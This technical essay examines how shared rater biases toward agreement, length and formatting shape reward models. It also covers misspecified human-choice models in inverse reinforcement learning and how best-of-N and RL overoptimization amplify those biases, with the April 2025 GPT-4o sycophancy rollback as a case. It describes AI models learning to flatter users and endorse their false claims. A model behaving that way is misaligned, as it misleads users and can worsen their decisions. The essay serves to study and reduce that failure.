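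The most detailed recent evidence makes the habit look weaker and more local than that. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between the answers of two models. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries in order to study differences in values. An AI grader placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. (On 299 test items, the grader's verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92 percent of the time.)

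The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
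| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the two responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59 percent of the time in the first two sets and 52 percent in the third. A 59 percent win rate corresponds to a bonus of about 0.36 points in a Bradley-Terry model. Even if all of that were bias, an agreeable answer that was 0.5 points worse in other respects would still usually lose. Some of the bonus is also deserved, because a user who states a correct fact should be told so.

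Only Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's misconceptions. This could explain the difference, since Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts. But the three sets also differ in their topics, instructions and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

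In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while changing little else. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, showing no general preference for flattery. Language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time, so replacing human raters with AI ones could introduce a shared error that the humans don't have.

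Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, got a different result with personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read a dilemma in which an online crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong, and then read an AI response that either sided with the user or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds. In both, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality. The two results may be compatible, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophantic answers effusively praised a stranger's opinion, and people probably like being told they were right in a quarrel more than they like reading compliments to somebody else.

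A reward model may not score agreeable answers higher on average, even if they win most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues proved that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers has the same sign as the average *log-odds* of the agreeing answer winning. The log-odds of a win rate p are log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose agreeing answers win 60 percent of comparisons in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is so bad that it wins only 1 percent. The log-odds are 0.41 in the nine cases and −4.60 in the tenth, for an average of −0.09, so agreeing answers score lower on average even though they win 54 percent of comparisons overall.

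They then measured this gap in public reward models, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an objection. For each prompt, they scored 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the responses that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent.

### Length and formatting

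The clearest habits raters share are preferences for longer answers and for formatted ones. Ferrara and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a data set of 30,847 judgments by 227 people. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73 percent of the time. Responses with Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold type, beat those without it almost as often, with log-odds of 0.98. If these preferences were entirely bias, b would be about 1, as in the flattery example.

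A 73 percent win rate for longer answers doesn't show that most raters favour length. Every rater might lean mildly towards longer answers, or 46 percent might always pick the longer one while the rest ignore length. A reward model would learn the same preference in both cases. Distinguishing them requires data that identify the raters, as MultiPref does.

Longer answers also tend to contain more, and raters may be rewarding the content. When Bharadwaj and colleagues artificially exaggerated length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, human preferences had an average correlation of −0.12 with these features, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. People apparently like long answers when the length adds substance, and don't much like padding. A reward model has to learn this distinction from the labels, and it may learn to favor length instead.

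The preference for formatting looks more like a real taste. In a sample of 2,500 of the comparisons used to train such reward models, when only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5 percent of the artificial pairs, and their rankings differed least from the human judges' choices on this feature.

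Reward models can differ in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of varying length. An older model favoured wordy answers, while the best recent ones may penalise them. This suggests that developers who know about a bias can overcorrect for it.

Ferrara and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether giving less weight to unusual raters removes the taste for length. Ordinary DPO on the MultiPref labels lengthened a small model's answers from about 295 to 385 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). When they adapted a method that moves weight away from the raters whose labels the model fits worst, the answers were 386 tokens long. A method that moves weight towards those raters gave about 390. The 386-token result comes from a single training run, but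 it is what one would expect if the taste is common among raters.

### Confident but false answers

Raters can't penalize an error they don't notice. If most raters miss the same mistake because the answer sounds authoritative, they will reward the answer's style without penalizing the mistake. In the formula, an unnoticed mistake removes part of Δr from the judgment, while the bonus for a confident tone remains.

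The evidence here is less direct than for length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training sample, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 percent of the time. This preference is weak and may reflect real expertise in some of the answers. Wu cites earlier work in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people. That would require raters who can be misled in a consistent direction, because a model could not learn this from purely random mistakes.

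The experiments of Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing how this happens. After reading or talking to the sycophantic AI, participants were surer that they, or the user in the story, had been in the right. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about 2 points for the written dilemmas and 1 point for the live conversations. In the written dilemmas, the crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong. So the sycophantic answer moved participants towards a view that outsiders thought wrong, and they still rated that answer as better. Asking them to check their ratings carefully would not have exposed the problem, because by then many of them believed the answer.

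### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

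OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

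A small bias in one signal is enough to do this if its weight is large enough. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest answer ahead of a flattering one by 0.5 points, and user feedback puts the flattering one ahead by 1. With a weight of w on the feedback and 1 − w on the primary signal, flattery wins as soon as w exceeds one third. (These numbers are only an illustration. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

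The tests before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

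Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems with personality, reliability or honesty, if necessary based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results were good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase and a way to collect feedback that weights long-term satisfaction heavily.

Rejecting outliers would probably not have helped. It could have removed automated clicks and users who press buttons at random, but according to OpenAI, ordinary users liked the update. The few expert testers who had doubts would have looked like the outliers if anyone had pooled their opinions with the users'.

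That conclusion is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the ratings. A minority of very active users may have supplied most of the thumbs-ups for flattering answers. In that case, their preference for flattery would have been contamination of the kind that robust methods handle, and limiting each user's influence would have reduced the bias. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which is consistent with either explanation.

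### When is a common preference an error?

All of this assumes that b is a mistake. A critic could object that developers collect preferences to find out what people want, so if most people want long, friendly, well-formatted answers, a developer who subtracts these preferences is imposing his own taste.

The algebra can't settle the matter, and Ferrara and colleagues call the choice normative. Practical results also give the opponent some support. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of length, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two length corrections that made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the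 longer answer.

One reply is that if users enjoy an answer today and regret it next month, their early rating was an error by their own standard. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real AI conversations with the potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting the user's judgments or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But those with markers that the user's value judgments or actions had been distorted often included signs of regret and had lower ratings. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction rests on the same idea.

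But raters regret a rating only if they find out the answer was false. Someone who still believes it a month later will rate it as highly as before. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic AI more than the other one and were more willing to use it again, so a follow-up survey might have just confirmed the bias. It is also unclear why a later opinion should always count for more, since people sometimes change their standards for bad reasons.

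*Checkable facts* give a firmer answer. If a user says that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, an answer that agrees is wrong no matter how many people prefer it. A developer who promises accurate information therefore has a standard that doesn't depend on the raters. That standard covers the most dangerous cases, which are agreement with false claims and confident mistakes. It doesn't settle how bluntly to correct the user, what to say about a contested moral question, or how long an answer should be. Ferrara and colleagues note that length has no natural target.

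The third reply is that some preferred answers harm the people who prefer them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants given sycophantic responses were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict, by 28 percent with written dilemmas and 10 percent with their own quarrels. The other person in the quarrel is also harmed, but isn't asked to rate the answer. This is the hardest point for the opponent to answer, because even on the opponent's own terms, a count of preferences is incomplete if it leaves out someone affected.

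The evidence for harm is limited. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do right after the exchange, not what they later did. Their standard for who was in the wrong came from an online crowd and probably reflects American norms, a limitation they acknowledge for their human comparisons. A developer also needs a view of what is good for people to call an effect harmful, and raters may reasonably reject that view. For example, someone who leaves a bad relationship after an AI took their side may have been misled or may have needed the encouragement.

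None of the three replies is a strong argument against the preference for Markdown. Hardly anyone regrets a bulleted list, no fact contradicts the preference, and it does little harm. If 73 percent of comparisons favour Markdown, a developer has no obvious reason to count that as an error unless raters start choosing formatted answers over better ones.

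## How far does a wrong model of human choice distort the inferred values?

Preference labels are one kind of evidence about what people want, but there is far more data on what people do, such as the routes they drive and the things they buy. Researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning* to try to infer people's goals from such behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a computer searches for the behaviour that maximises it, whereas in the inverse version the computer is given the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed this as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

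The analyst describes the world as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities of where each action leads. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of a reward for every step of delay. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. To get from a policy to a reward, the analyst has to assume some link between the two. The most common one is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality:

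P(action a in state s) is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that someone can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. β measures how reliably people choose the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never make a mistake. With two options and β = 1, this choice model is the Bradley-Terry model, so a wrong assumption about how wants lead to choices is also a problem when values are inferred from preference labels.

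### Actions, information and plans

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an analyst can misjudge the actions open to a person, the information the person has, or the plans behind the behaviour. Someone who can't drive and takes the bus every day may seem to love buses. If the analyst assumes that people know everything relevant, someone who walks to a café that has already closed seems to have wanted a walk. A person who keeps forgetting passwords seems to enjoy resetting them.

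When people follow long-term plans, a model can predict most of their actions and still be wrong about what they value, as with the shopper and the cold drinks. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply likes boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99 percent of the days. A model with the right goal but a few errors about how the task leads to it may be correct on fewer days.

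Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality watches her relax for six days and becomes very confident that finishing the paper is worth less to her than the effort. When she writes it, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because under that assumption the analyst can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. An analyst who allows that Alice may give too much weight to the immediate future never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

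### A short-sighted person read as a patient one

Suppose a woman must choose between a treat tomorrow that is really worth 1 point to her and a reward in five days that is really worth 4. Her discount factor is 0.6 per day, so today the treat feels worth 0.60 and the later reward feels worth 4 × 0.6⁵ = 0.31. With β = 5, she takes the treat with probability σ(5 × (0.60 − 0.31)) = 0.81.

The analyst knows β and the value of the treat, and wants to find the value R of the later reward. If the analyst assumes a patient discount factor of 0.95, R has to satisfy

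5 × (0.95 − 0.95⁵ × R) = 1.44

which gives R = 0.85. The analyst concludes that she values the later reward less than the treat, although she values it four times as much.

| Assumed discount factor per day | Inferred value of the later reward (true value 4) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 2.45 |
| 0.6 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.75 |

Every row reproduces the 81 percent exactly, so this choice can't show which row is right, however often she repeats it. (The example also treats her impatience as a mistake. If she really cares that little about next week, someone who wants to help her should just get her the treat.)

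In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ran this kind of inference on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They found that treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In one small maze, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer of two rewards because the other is beyond that range. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the other, or more.

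In many cases the analyst did much better by assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, than by assuming noisy rationality. In the table, too, an assumed factor of 0.7 gives the wrong number but clearly the right order.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the analyst models it correctly. They simulated a driver with one of four preferences about speed and other features of the trip. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under every preference, so the analyst learned almost nothing (0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake under some preferences but not others, and the analyst learned 0.70 units. Both results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the bias. Real people have several biases, some not yet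 described, so an analyst may not know which to assume.

### What each standard model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors in the common models of human choice still allow a correct inference when data are unlimited. Besides noisy rationality, they considered perfect optimality and *maximal causal entropy*, in which people maximise reward plus a weighted bonus for keeping their actions random. They counted the inferred reward as correct if it led to the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

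| Assumed link | Same best policies guaranteed | Same order of all policies guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only if the link is exactly right | Never |
| Noisy rationality | If people take the best actions most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The assumption that people always choose the best action is not robust at all, because any change in which actions they take implies a different set of best actions, and so a different reward. Noisy rationality is a much more robust assumption. For example, if people choose the best action 60 percent of the time and otherwise pick at random, the noisy-rationality formula is wrong, but the inferred reward still leads to the right behaviour.

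The condition for noisy rationality is similar to the median's requirement that most of the data be uncorrupted. Careless mistakes satisfy the condition as long as people still choose the best action most often. The short-sighted woman violates it because she takes the worse option 81 percent of the time. Raters who usually prefer a flattering answer to a better one also violate it.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the weaker standard, because some rewards don't affect behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives 9 points for entering a room and takes away 10 for leaving it at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth 9 points on entry, so the two cancel and behaviour doesn't change. An analyst who assumes 0.9 therefore can't rule out such rewards and penalties. If the true factor is 0.95, the penalty is worth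 9.5 points on entry, and entering the room loses half a point overall. If the reward and penalty are a thousand times larger, entering loses 500 points, which outweighs everything else in the building.

The test is all or nothing, so the theorem shows only that exact agreement isn't guaranteed. Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong discount factor would usually give a similar reward. An analyst who knows that rewards have a simple form can also rule out many strange alternatives, such as the payments for the room.

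### Small errors in the model

In their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate replaced the all-or-nothing test with a distance. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

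One of Skalse and Abate's theorems covers every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including noisy rationality. It shows that two rewards can be almost a full distance of 1 apart and still produce behaviour that differs by an arbitrarily small amount. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, response A wins 50.5 percent of the time if it leads by 0.02 points and 49.5 percent if it trails by 0.02. A bias that shifts the win rate by one percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the order of the two responses.

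Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, although their first theorem is just as pessimistic. It concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour matches the analyst's model almost perfectly but who strongly favours tiny intervals around those actions. The intervals contain all the data but are so narrow that they hardly affect the overall difference between person and model. The inferred reward can then be wrong by most of the possible range. But the bias has to be tailored to the data set, and Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

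Their second theorem gives a limit on the error. Let θ* be the true reward parameters, θ̃ the inferred ones, π* the person's real policy and π̃ the assumed one. Then, on average over data sets,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π*‖π̃)]

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that the person visits. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it limits the *squared* error, so halving the guaranteed error takes a model four times as close to the person's behaviour.

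The theorem's bound is correct in the flattery example, but it is loose enough to allow the raters' entire shared bias. That bias turned a true deficit of 0.5 into a fitted lead of 0.5, an error of 1 point. The divergence between the raters' real choices and the assumed ones is 0.12. If the analyst knows that the lead is between −0.5 and 0.5, then c is 0.15 and the theorem limits the error to about 1.3 points. If the lead could be anywhere between −3 and 3, c falls to 0.018 and the limit rises to 3.7 points.

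For short-sightedness Hong and colleagues derived a further bound on the divergence itself:

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* is the person's own. One of the test worlds has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's factor is 0.9, the bound is 1,200. The reward to be inferred was between 1 and 4, so its squared error couldn't exceed 9 anyway. The bound is useful only when the two discount factors are very close or both are well below 1.

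### Are the assumptions realistic?

The linear bound assumes two things, the first being that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and it can fail in the example of the room with a reward for entering and a penalty for leaving.

The second assumption is *strong log-concavity*, and the constant c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This is plausible for choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, and it holds for the Bradley-Terry model as long as the scores stay within a limited range. But a student might go to bed early if she doesn't care about tomorrow's exam, stay up to study if she cares somewhat, and go to bed early to be rested if she cares a great deal. Hong and colleagues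 give a similar counterexample from a small maze, where going up is best when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between. The assumption seems reasonable for simple comparisons but doubtful for behaviour that involves planning.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. They simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged the physics, both in mazes and in Lunar Lander, a simple video game. The errors in the inferred reward were small whenever the simulated behaviour was close to the model. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Estimates of the landing pad's position, inferred from this behaviour, improved steadily as the assumed policy moved closer to that of the real players.

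That test was fairly easy because the unknown reward was a single number and the researchers improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' actual behaviour, so every change moved it in the right direction. Developers who don't know the truth might correct one bias and introduce another. They also can't learn the bias and the reward together from a single data set just by preferring the simplest combination of the two, according to a 2018 proof cited by Skalse and Abate.

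Much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from how they measure error. For leads of 0.02 and −0.02, the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use is 0.0016, while the distance that Skalse and Abate use is 1, the maximum. The smaller number is the better guide if people choose almost at random because they are nearly indifferent, since reversing the order then does them little harm. But if they do so because the question confuses them, the larger number is better, because the same win rates may hide something they care about a lot. Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) frames the practical question as how much misspecification someone has to remove before the inferences become accurate.

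### Options the person never saw

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies mistakes about what people could have chosen. In its opening example, a shop sells an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. If a robot assumes she saw both, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

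Suppose the robot starts out assigning equal probability to the shopper wanting value for money and wanting flashy packaging. In either case, the bag she prefers is worth 1 point to her and the other 0, and β = 2. A shopper who saw both bags would buy the flashy one 12 percent of the time if she wanted value and 88 percent of the time if she wanted flashy packaging. After she buys the flashy bag once, the robot applies Bayes' rule and assigns an 88 percent probability to her wanting flashy packaging. After three such trips, the probability is 99.8 percent. But she had no choice on any of the trips, so the correct probability is still 50 percent.

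The inferred values can even be the opposite of the true ones. In one simulation, a person wanted to cross a grid quickly and avoid lava, but only two routes were available, both bad, and the person took the slightly better one. Every other route on the robot's list of possible routes was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long journey with as much lava as possible.

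The next table gives the *regret* in simulations with 24 cases of each kind. Regret here is how much less reward a robot gets than one that knows the person's real options.

| Mistake about the options | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| The person had the best option; each list contains options missing from the other | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| The person lacked the best option; the robot's list contains all of the person's options and more | 0.23 | 1.6 |
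| The person lacked the best option; each list contains options missing from the other | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most mistakes did no harm, though a few did a great deal. Freedman and colleagues also proved that mistakes about the options have no effect on average if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each list is equally likely to be the real one. They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because the worst results came from lists that left out some of the person's real alternatives. A longer list wouldn't help the peanut shopper, whose robot already had too long a list.

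Preference labels partly avoid this problem. The developers know which two responses the rater had on screen, but not how much of each the rater read.

### Raters who want different things

A reward model usually learns from many raters, but the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, as if one person had supplied all the labels. If the raters want different things, that score is a compromise between their preferences, and the form of the model determines what kind of compromise it is.

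Suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often. At the best fit, the model predicts for each response exactly the number of wins that it really had:

sum over j of σ(r_i − r_j) = sum over j of p_ij

where p_ij is the share of raters who prefer response i to response j, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win. The left side increases with r_i, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score. Ranking by average win rate is an old voting rule, the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan and colleagues show in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that preference learning follows this rule when something the data don't record, such as who the rater is, affects the choices.

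This can hurt a minority with strong preferences. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students, and a minority with low incomes care a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. Suppose that 20 percent of students gain 10 points from an answer that mentions the grants, and the other 80 percent lose 1 point because the answer is longer. On average the mention is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But it wins only

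0.2 × σ(10) + 0.8 × σ(−1) = 0.415

of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.34 points *below* the answer without it. If the grants were worth 1,000 points to the minority, the win rate would still be 41.5 percent, because nobody can prefer an answer more than 100 percent of the time.

The cap on each rater's influence works much like Huber's loss. It protects against a few raters with absurd opinions, but also discounts those few who have a lot at stake. Correcting for random flips makes this worse, as it did for flattery. Assuming a 10 percent flip rate would widen the deficit from 0.34 to 0.43 points.

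The ranking can also depend on which responses the developers include. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60 percent of comparisons, so a reward model trained on those two alone scores A higher. If the developers add C and the raters' preferences stay the same, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 70 percent, because everyone prefers B to C. The model then scores B about 0.3 points higher than A.

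Repeated labels can help tell noise from a real difference between groups. In the student example, two labels on the same pair would agree 51 percent of the time if they came from two randomly chosen students, and 69 percent of the time if they came from one student who had forgotten the first label before giving the second. If the disagreement were only noise, the two figures would be equal.

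## What does strong optimization do to a shared error?

A reward model's accuracy on labelled data is an average over ordinary responses, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusually high-scoring responses that developers use the model to find or produce. Suppose a reward model scores 99 percent of responses correctly but gives its highest scores to the other 1 percent, which are worthless. Generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score then yields a worthless response with probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is 1 percent for a single response, 47 percent for N = 64 and 99 percent for N = 500. Bad values in 1 percent of the data would hardly move a median, but they can determine the result of best-of-N selection because it picks the response with the most extreme score.

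Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the general case with a curve Q(u), the average true value of responses whose score beats a fraction u of the others. The expected true value of the selected response is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) moves towards u = 1. They proved that V can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring responses are worse than lower-scoring ones.

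Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good result after optimization. But at any fixed level of error, a bad result remains possible. They attribute this mainly to the shift from the responses in the data to those that optimization favours.

### Best-of-N with a shared bias

Suppose the quality q and the flattery s of a response are independent standard normal variables, and the reward model has learned the score q + bs from raters who share a taste for flattery. The scores have variance 1 + b², so the highest of N scores is m_N√(1 + b²) on average, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables.

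Part of a high score comes from quality and part from flattery, in proportion to what each contributes to the variance. A response with score p has an expected quality of p/(1 + b²) and an expected flattery of bp/(1 + b²). Putting in the average top score gives

expected quality = m_N / √(1 + b²)

expected flattery = b m_N / √(1 + b²)

If each unit of flattery does harm c, the true value is q − cs, and its expected value for the selected response is

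m_N (1 − bc) / √(1 + b²)

The true value rises with N if bc is below 1 and falls if bc is above 1. The table uses b = 1. In its last column the harm is 0.3s², so a slightly flattering answer does little damage, but a very flattering or very rude one does a lot. All values are changes from a single random response.

| N | Score | Quality | True value, c = 0.5 | True value, c = 2 | True value, harm 0.3s² |
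|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.54 | −1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 | −1.77 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.15 | −2.29 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.36 | −2.72 | 0.63 |

The score rises in the same way whatever the harm, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell these cases apart.

A biased reward model can still be well worth using. With b = 1 and harmless flattery, selection improves quality by 71 percent as much as it would with an unbiased model. If the bias is weak, selection backfires only when the favored feature is very harmful. In two of the human data sets, the bonus for agreeable answers was about 0.36 points. If quality varies between responses by about one point, each unit of agreement would have to do 2.8 points of harm before selection backfired.

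Random label errors behave differently. They add an estimation error to the score that has nothing to do with flattery or quality. If its standard deviation is τ, the selected response has an expected quality of m_N/√(1 + τ²), which never falls as N grows. In the simplest case τ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. If τ is 1 with 1,000 labels, selection achieves 71 percent of the possible improvement, but with 4,000 labels it achieves 89 percent and with 100,000 more than 99 percent. The b stays the same however many labels there are. (Random swaps in Wu's best-of-N test likewise shrank the gain without reversing it.)

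### From a slight preference to a habit

Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20 percent of its responses, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 points higher than every correction. That gap corresponds to raters choosing agreement over correction 62 percent of the time. Training raises the rate of agreement to 29 percent at β = 1, 75 percent at β = 0.2, and 97 percent at β = 0.1.

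Shapira and colleagues derived the general condition. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement after training is E[A e^(r/β)] / E[e^(r/β)], where the averages are over the original model's responses. Subtracting the original rate E[A] leaves

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average e^(r/β) than corrections. If the original model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, the covariance is close to zero and moderate optimization has little effect. By the same argument, best-of-N selection changes the rate of agreement by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of responses that a given response outscores.

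When the penalty is strong, e^(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β, so only the average scores of the two groups matter. The gap between those averages has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement, so training makes agreement more common if the raters favour it on that measure. When the penalty is weak, the highest scores dominate and training can shift behaviour the other way. Suppose agreeing responses all score 1, while corrections score 0 except for an excellent 1 percent that score 5. At β = 2, the averages of e^(r/β) are 1.65 for agreement and 1.11 for correction, so training makes agreement more common. At β = 0.5, they are 7.4 and 221, so training makes agreement rarer. A few flattering responses with very high scores would instead make it more common.

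Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on the factual prompts described earlier, which they sorted by whether a reward model scored agreement or correction higher on average. A separate language model generated N responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. As N grew, the selected responses were sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on prompts where correction had. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

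The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses, so the setup partly guarantees the result. The result does show that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. But Shapira and colleagues used finished reward models and didn't vary the bias in the labels, so only the theory covers how raters' bias reaches the scores. They also concede that they used different instructions to generate the agreeing and correcting responses, and that the reward models may have scored the more encouraging style higher.

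### Measurements of overoptimization

*Overoptimization* means that true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by putting a fixed "gold" reward model in the place of human raters. Proxy models learned from its labels, and Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxies and recorded the gold score, which rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve has the form

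R(d) = d(a − k log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, and a and k depend on the proxy's size and data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/k − 1) and is gone at 2.7 times that distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't reduce overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse.

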